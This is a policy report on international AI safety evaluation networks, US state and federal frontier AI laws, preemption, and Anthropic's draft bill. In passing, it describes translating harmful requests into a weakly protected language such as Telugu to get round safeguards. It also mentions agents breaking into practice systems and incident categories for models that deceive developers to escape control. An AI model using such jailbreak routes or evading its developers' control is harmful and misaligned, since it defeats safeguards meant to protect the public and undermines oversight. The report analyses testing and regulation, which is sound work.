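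The institutes began in November 2024 with a pilot on one of Meta's Llama models. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in different languages, and its tendency to invent facts when answering questions about a supplied text.

Singapore's institute then led a larger exercise that tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The participants gave the models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, which covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both people and an AI model graded the answers.

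The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the AI grader varied too, so some of the difference between two languages could come from the grading. The institutes concluded that testers need translations that make sense in the local culture and clearer instructions for human graders.

Suppose a shared test required a model to refuse 95% of harmful requests, and a model refused 97% in nine languages but only 90% in Telugu. Its average would be 96.3%, so it would pass. But an attacker could translate a request into Telugu, so the weakest language matters more than the average for deliberate misuse. If an AI graded the answers and mistook 5% of proper refusals for harmful answers, even the model's 97% score in English would fall to about 92%, and a model that met the standard would fail.

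In July 2025 the network moved on to testing AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led the cybersecurity tests. The main purpose was to learn how to test agents, so the results are not a ranking of models.

Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because testers must also choose their tools, how long they may work and how many attempts they get. If an agent breaks into a practice system in 20% of independent attempts, an institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. An institute that allows ten attempts will find that the agent gets in at least once with a probability of

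1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Both results are correct, but under a 50% limit one would pass and the other would fail. A shared test therefore has to specify the set-up as carefully as the questions. The standard reporting format promised in Paris would help, provided it includes the details of the set-up as well as the final score.

The joint exercises have mostly used public benchmarks. Cooperating on tests for biological weapons or serious hacking will be harder, because the test questions themselves can be dangerous. Pairs of close allies may manage it first. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

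### Equivalence clauses in American state laws

Working equivalence clauses already exist inside the United States. California, New York and Illinois each let a developer follow a qualifying federal standard in place of some state requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. For Rowan, the imaginary developer whose model weights were stolen, the process would go like this:

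1. The federal government adopts a rule on reporting AI incidents.
2. A state agency decides whether the rule is "substantially equivalent" to the state's own, or stricter, and if so recognises it.
3. Rowan files a declaration that it will follow the federal rule.
4. As long as Rowan obeys the federal rule, it counts as obeying the matching state rule. If it misses the federal deadline, it has broken state law too.

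California and New York accept compliance with federal standards in place of their own only for incident reports. Illinois also accepts it for safety frameworks and the yearly independent audit. The law firm notes that the state agencies have broad discretion over which federal standards qualify, so a weak federal rule would not automatically count. This is the main difference from preemption, in which federal law displaces state law whether or not the state considers it good enough.

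Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of the firm's September 2026 analysis, so these clauses may never be used. They also apply only to federal standards, so even a prompt report from Rowan to the AI Office in Brussels would not satisfy New York law.

"Substantially equivalent" could be difficult to apply even to incident reports. For example, a federal rule with a 24-hour deadline that covered only cyberattacks would be stricter than New York's rule on time but weaker on coverage. Officials could at least compare the two, because both would specify events and deadlines.

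Illinois's clause on safety frameworks is harder to apply well because the state sets no required level of safety. Its officials could find a federal rule on frameworks equivalent by comparing what each rule requires a framework to contain, without learning whether either rule makes models safe.

### What would make two countries' regimes equivalent

Judging whether countries' rules are equivalent has proved difficult in data protection. The EU lets companies send personal data freely to countries whose protection is "essentially equivalent" to its own. The European Commission twice approved arrangements with the United States, but the EU's highest court struck them down in 2015 and 2020, mainly because of American surveillance law, which companies could not change by promising to handle data carefully.

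An AI regulator would similarly have to look beyond another country's safety statute and check, for example, whether officials there can order a company to keep an incident secret or whether politicians can soften a testing institute's findings.

For frontier models, equivalence could mean that two regimes require similar procedures or that they reach the same verdicts. Similar procedures are easier to check but prove less, since two developers can both follow the EU's Code of Practice yet set very different limits on risk. To reach the same verdicts, two countries would need to cover the same models and harms, set similar limits, and run tests that usually agree. Each would also have to tell the other about failures it found later.

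Governments could measure agreement between their testers, but a single percentage can mislead. Suppose two institutes test the same 20 models. Both pass 17 and both fail one, and each fails one model that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the models, but they would have agreed on about 82% (0.9² + 0.1²) if each had failed 10% at random. They also agree on only one of the three models that at least one of them failed. A regulator should care most about agreement on the dangerous models, and there may be too few of them to measure it well.

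No two existing regimes could meet this test for the level of safety, because none with frontier rules has set a numerical limit on catastrophic risk. Smaller agreements are more realistic. The EU and the United States accept many of each other's inspections of medicine factories, but each still decides for itself which drugs to approve. AI regulators could likewise accept test results from a foreign institute but decide on release themselves. They could also agree on one form for incident reports, which would save developers work without requiring anyone to trust a foreign regulator's judgment.

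### Which disagreements a better text could settle

Differences over which harms count are probably the easiest for negotiators to handle. China's compulsory rules define safety largely by content, including political content, but its official guidance also lists weapons and loss of control as dangers. A treaty could cover those dangers and leave each country's speech rules alone. *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, argues that the American and Chinese models of governance are built into the two countries' technologies. If so, a common test would not make their AI systems politically neutral, but it could still show whether those systems help someone make a weapon.

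Countries also tolerate different amounts of risk, and better wording cannot remove that difference. If three countries would accept a yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, the strictest common minimum standard that all three would accept is 1 in 1,000. The more cautious countries could set stricter rules at home, but they would still be exposed to a disaster that began in the least cautious one. An agreement could at least require each country to state its limit, so that the differences are visible.

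Clearer drafting could partly solve the problem of secrecy by specifying which details of a test governments publish and which they keep secret. Governments would find it much harder to share tests built on unfixed flaws in real software, because their intelligence agencies may want to use those flaws. The NSA, for example, would not give them to China, however the text defined "non-sensitive".

Reducing the inequality in testing capacity requires money and people. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries with bodies like Britain's institute, often set up with British help. But the founding budgets of the institutes in Canada, Australia and Singapore were each less than a tenth of the £80 million a year that Britain's now receives. Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries. This could help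 them check frontier models without building a large institute of their own.

A country that cannot test a model has to rely on someone else's assessment of it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the British institute's own access to new models has been under threat. If a developer withdrew that access, every country relying on the institute's results would lose them too.

A better text is less likely to settle the rivalry between the United States and China than any other disagreement. Each may fear that a limit would slow its own developers while the other country's developers carried on in secret. The two governments also disagree about institutions, since the American government opposes new ones and China prefers the United Nations.

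Hostile governments have sometimes agreed on limits when each could check the other's compliance from a distance. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections.

An open-weight release might be the AI equivalent of an atmospheric nuclear test, because any government can download the model and test it, as America's testing centre has already done with Chinese models. A training run inside a guarded data centre is more like an underground test. A rule for released open-weight models could therefore work with little trust between the two countries, but a rule for unreleased models would need inspectors or some technical way of checking a training run from outside.

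## Whether one standard would be better than several

Even if governments could agree on a single standard and check that everyone followed it, they might do better with several. Americans are already having this argument, with some members of Congress wanting one national rule for frontier models and several states wanting to keep writing their own.

### The case for one standard

The argument for a single standard usually has four premises:

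1. The worst harms cross borders.
2. Developers can move, or choose where to train and release their models.
3. The laxest regime therefore sets the real level of risk for everyone.
4. Duplicate rules cost effort without adding safety.

The first premise is true of most harms that frontier rules cover. A virus spreads between countries, and a hacker in one country can attack computers in another. But this only supports a minimum that applies everywhere, not a limit on how strict a country can be.

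The second premise has much less evidence behind it. The best-known cases of companies withholding AI products from a strict jurisdiction, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama models in Europe, arose mainly from data protection law. A convincing case would be a developer that could show it moved a laboratory or withheld a model because of a frontier safety rule. A developer that moves a laboratory is also still bound by the laws of the places where it sells its models.

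Developers have also accepted delays that no law requires. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September. A company can end a voluntary delay when a rival catches up, so these cases are imperfect evidence about compulsory delays. They are still some evidence that a few weeks of required testing would not drive a developer out of a large market.

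The third premise depends on the second. Suppose ten countries each host one developer. In nine of them, strict rules keep the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1%, while lax rules in the tenth allow 1%. The chance of a disaster somewhere is about 1.9% a year, and the lax country accounts for roughly half of it. If all ten developers moved to the lax country, the chance would rise to about 9.6%. So if developers mostly stay where they are, the strict rules prevent much harm even though one country refuses to adopt them.

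In the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warns of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Lehane argues that a patchwork takes resources away from safety, especially at start-ups. But the state frontier laws place their heaviest duties on companies with revenues above $500 million. If all 50 states required their own incident report and each took 20 hours to write, the reports would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. A large developer could easily pay for that work, but it would be a poor use of security staff who were still trying to stop an intruder. A shared form would avoid the duplicate work with almost no loss of safety.

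Duplicate tests can help because a second tester may find faults that the first one missed. If two independent teams each catch 60% of serious faults, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. If both use the same questions, the second team may find nothing new. Each extra team with deep access also increases the risk that model weights or dangerous test questions will leak.

Lehane makes a stronger argument that states should leave national security reviews to federal experts, who have access to classified systems. A state evaluator could hardly repeat the NSA's hacking tests without seeing them. This is a good reason to have one federal tester for some risks, but it is not a reason for states to have no rules of their own.

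### The case for several

People who prefer several standards usually cite uncertainty about AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) found no consensus on which risks were most pressing, and major uncertainty about how to evaluate future systems. It therefore recommended that Parliament leave most technical details, such as thresholds and testing methods, to expert bodies that could change them. But it also called for Britain to stay as consistent as possible with the United States and the EU, so uncertainty can lead people to support flexible rules without supporting rival standards.

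Recent American history is better evidence for the value of several rule-makers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If the moratorium had passed, California might not have been able to enact SB 53 that September, and Illinois might not have added its audit. Less than a year after the vote, members of Congress put versions of both into a federal draft.

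*Tying the Hands of States*, by the American consumer group PIRG, describes this as a general advantage of state laws. Other states can copy a policy that works, and if a policy fails, the state can change it quickly and the failure will not have affected the whole country. However, the history of the frontier laws shows only that ideas spread, because Congress began borrowing from the states before anyone had measured whether their laws reduced risk.

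A single rule-maker also gives lobbyists a single target. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to industry self-regulation and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive was proposing how to slow AI down. A national regulator that relied on such companies for expertise could have a similar problem.

Governments can also misuse a central power. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) write in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that the Trump administration used export controls as a "kill switch" in a case involving Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. They call that authority opaque and want Congress to hold it to the same standards as the rest of AI law.

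Having several regulators only partly protects against regulatory capture, because small regulators can be easier to influence. Industry pressure helped weaken California's SB 53, and New York's AI office is still tiny. But if lobbyists captured the New York office, California could still enforce its own law.

### What the experiments could teach

PIRG's argument assumes that a failed policy mostly harms the state that tried it. This is reasonable for rules about hiring software, for example, but not for a policy that fails to prevent a pandemic, since the other 49 states would suffer too and nobody could reverse the result.

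Comparing severe outcomes would also take too long. Suppose one regime has four serious incidents a year and another of the same size has two. Researchers would need about 70 incidents in total, or nearly 12 years of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they instead counted near misses, at 40 and 20 a year, they would need about 14 months, though both places would still be using the same models.

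States can still learn a lot about procedures. New York and California could compare whether a 72-hour reporting deadline produces earlier warnings than a 15-day one, or only less informative reports. Illinois could publish how often auditors find that a developer broke its own plan. Officials can answer these questions without anyone being hurt. But a state cannot safely test how lax a rule can be, so there is a strong case for experimenting only above some minimum standard.

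### Floors and ceilings

A US federal standard can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules but not weaker ones, or a ceiling, which states may not exceed. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organisation, gives the Clean Water Act's pollution standards as an example of a floor. A uniform national rule that displaces state law is both a floor and a ceiling, although the debate in Washington is almost entirely about the ceiling.

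If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports but let states be stricter (a floor), New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. If Congress barred stricter state rules (a ceiling), New Yorkers would have to wait up to five times as long for a report.

Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that federal floors and ceilings have fundamentally different effects on institutions. One difference is who can correct a mistake by Congress. If a federal floor is too lax, any state can adopt a stricter rule for its own residents, but only Congress can correct a ceiling that is too lax. States can't relax a floor that is too strict, but when harms are irreversible, excessive laxity is probably the more important error to guard against.

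### The Great American AI Act

The main attempt at a national rule is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for comment on 4 June 2026. Much of its frontier section resembles the state laws. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, and frontier developers would report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

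The draft's audits go further than Illinois's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, each large developer would have to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year of enactment and then every six months. The auditor would check compliance and assess whether the developer's precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate. Larch, the imaginary company that promised only to use "suitable" methods, could pass an audit in Illinois by following its vague plan, but a federal auditor could report that the plan was inadequate. The federal testing centre could order extra audits after an incident. However, the draft doesn't appear to set a required level of safety, so two licensed auditors could still disagree about what was adequate.

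The federal draft's rules on incident reports are stronger than the state laws in some ways and weaker in others. They would cover incidents that have not caused actual harm, so the theft of Rowan's model weights would probably qualify. But they omit the states' category for models that deceive their developers to escape control, and they give developers longer to report than New York and Illinois do. If the federal rule were only a minimum, states could keep their stronger provisions, and the public would get the better version of each.

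For three years, the national standard would bar states from making or enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model, so it would not be a minimum that states could build on, at least at first. This would mainly block the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still apply general laws and regulate how companies offer or use AI after release.

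If the draft became law on 1 July 2027, for example, the state frontier laws would probably stop applying to model development that day. The first federal audit might not happen until July 2028, six months after Illinois's audit duty would have begun. The states would not get their powers back until July 2030, and three years is a long time in a field where some people expect AI to begin fully automating its own research in 2027.

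The line between development and use would also cause disputes. A state could probably still require chatbots to tell users that they are AI. But if the state required a developer to retrain a chatbot to stop encouraging self-harm, a court would have to decide whether the rule regulated the product or the model's development. Beier and MacCarthy consider the distinction a loophole, because the leading companies both develop models and offer them to the public.

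Newsweek reported that the full draft had not been formally introduced by early December, but its frontier rules are in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte introduced that bill on 23 July, with Trahan among the original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

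### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

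Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developers they assessed, as long as it did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department. The department could then stop the model only by going to a federal court.

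Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though he prefers its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. The two federal proposals differ most on who checks developers and who can change the rules:

| | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
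| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register, but certify themselves |
| Stopping a model | Attorneys general can seek a court order over a violation | The Commerce Department must convince a court that a severe harm is imminent |
| Changing the details | The Commerce Department can write rules | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State frontier laws | Displaced for three years | Displaced, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

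Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This seems likely, since the developer chooses the evaluator and benefits from a lenient one.

The word "imminent" could be an even bigger weakness. Suppose testers find that a model would help a beginner make a biological weapon, but know of nobody trying to make one. A court could find the danger severe but not imminent. By the time officials could name an attacker, withdrawing the model might no longer stop the attack.

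Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, objects that the court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This omission may matter less than Calvin suggests, because the department would already have had to prove a severe risk to the public. The administration's use of export controls is also a reasonable argument for involving a court. But a court can protect a company from arbitrary officials without such a narrow test for when officials may act.

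Anthropic soon decided to revise part of the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hashim reported that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, admitted that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough".

### Who gains from a floor and who from a ceiling

OpenAI wants a national standard, and Lehane called the Obernolte and Trahan draft "a productive step forward". It has also asked California to toughen its law, so it does not simply want the weakest rule. But a company that sells the same model everywhere still benefits from knowing that no state will suddenly add a requirement.

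Anthropic's position has changed more. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the company's own framework. That framework called for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, but the October bill gave the Commerce Department no power to set such standards. On this point the bill did not meet Anthropic's condition, although a spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the framework's proposals.

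On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed five considerably stricter principles for legislation, including compulsory testing and limits on how quickly AI may improve itself (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei 2026). *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh 2026) reports that he wants the government to be able to block training runs as well as releases, and wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. If Anthropic writes a bill along these lines, it will have to drop much of what it circulated in October.

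State officials have the most to lose from a ceiling. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Newsweek that continued state leadership was "critical". A three-year ban on regulating model development would almost certainly block the limits on research computing in California's SB 27. It would probably also stop the state from suspending a model's training under AB 1, though perhaps not from suspending its release.

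Safety groups mostly want a strong federal law that states can add to, and two of them are behind AB 1 and SB 27. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argues that if Congress does displace state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

People in the 47 states without a frontier law would gain some legal protection from either kind of national rule. But they may already benefit from other states' strict laws, because a safety framework or an audit covers a developer's whole business. A federal ceiling weaker than Illinois's law could therefore make people in Alabama less safe too.

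Supporters of a ceiling have one good reply, which is that Congress may be unable to pass any federal law without a ceiling. The industry has less reason to support new duties if states can keep adding to them. Beier and MacCarthy suggest a narrower bargain in which federal law alone would govern catastrophic risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks, and states would keep their powers over consumer protection, privacy and liability. This would give developers one rule on the subjects where classified knowledge matters most. It would also make the whole country depend on that rule for the two dangers where a mistake could be hardest to undo.

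Any version will need support from both parties. Before the midterm elections, the Institute for Law & AI explained that Republicans would need several Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, which usually takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Democrats will control both houses from January, but they will probably need Republican votes in the Senate for the same reason. They will probably also need the signature of a president who has signed an order to curtail state AI laws.
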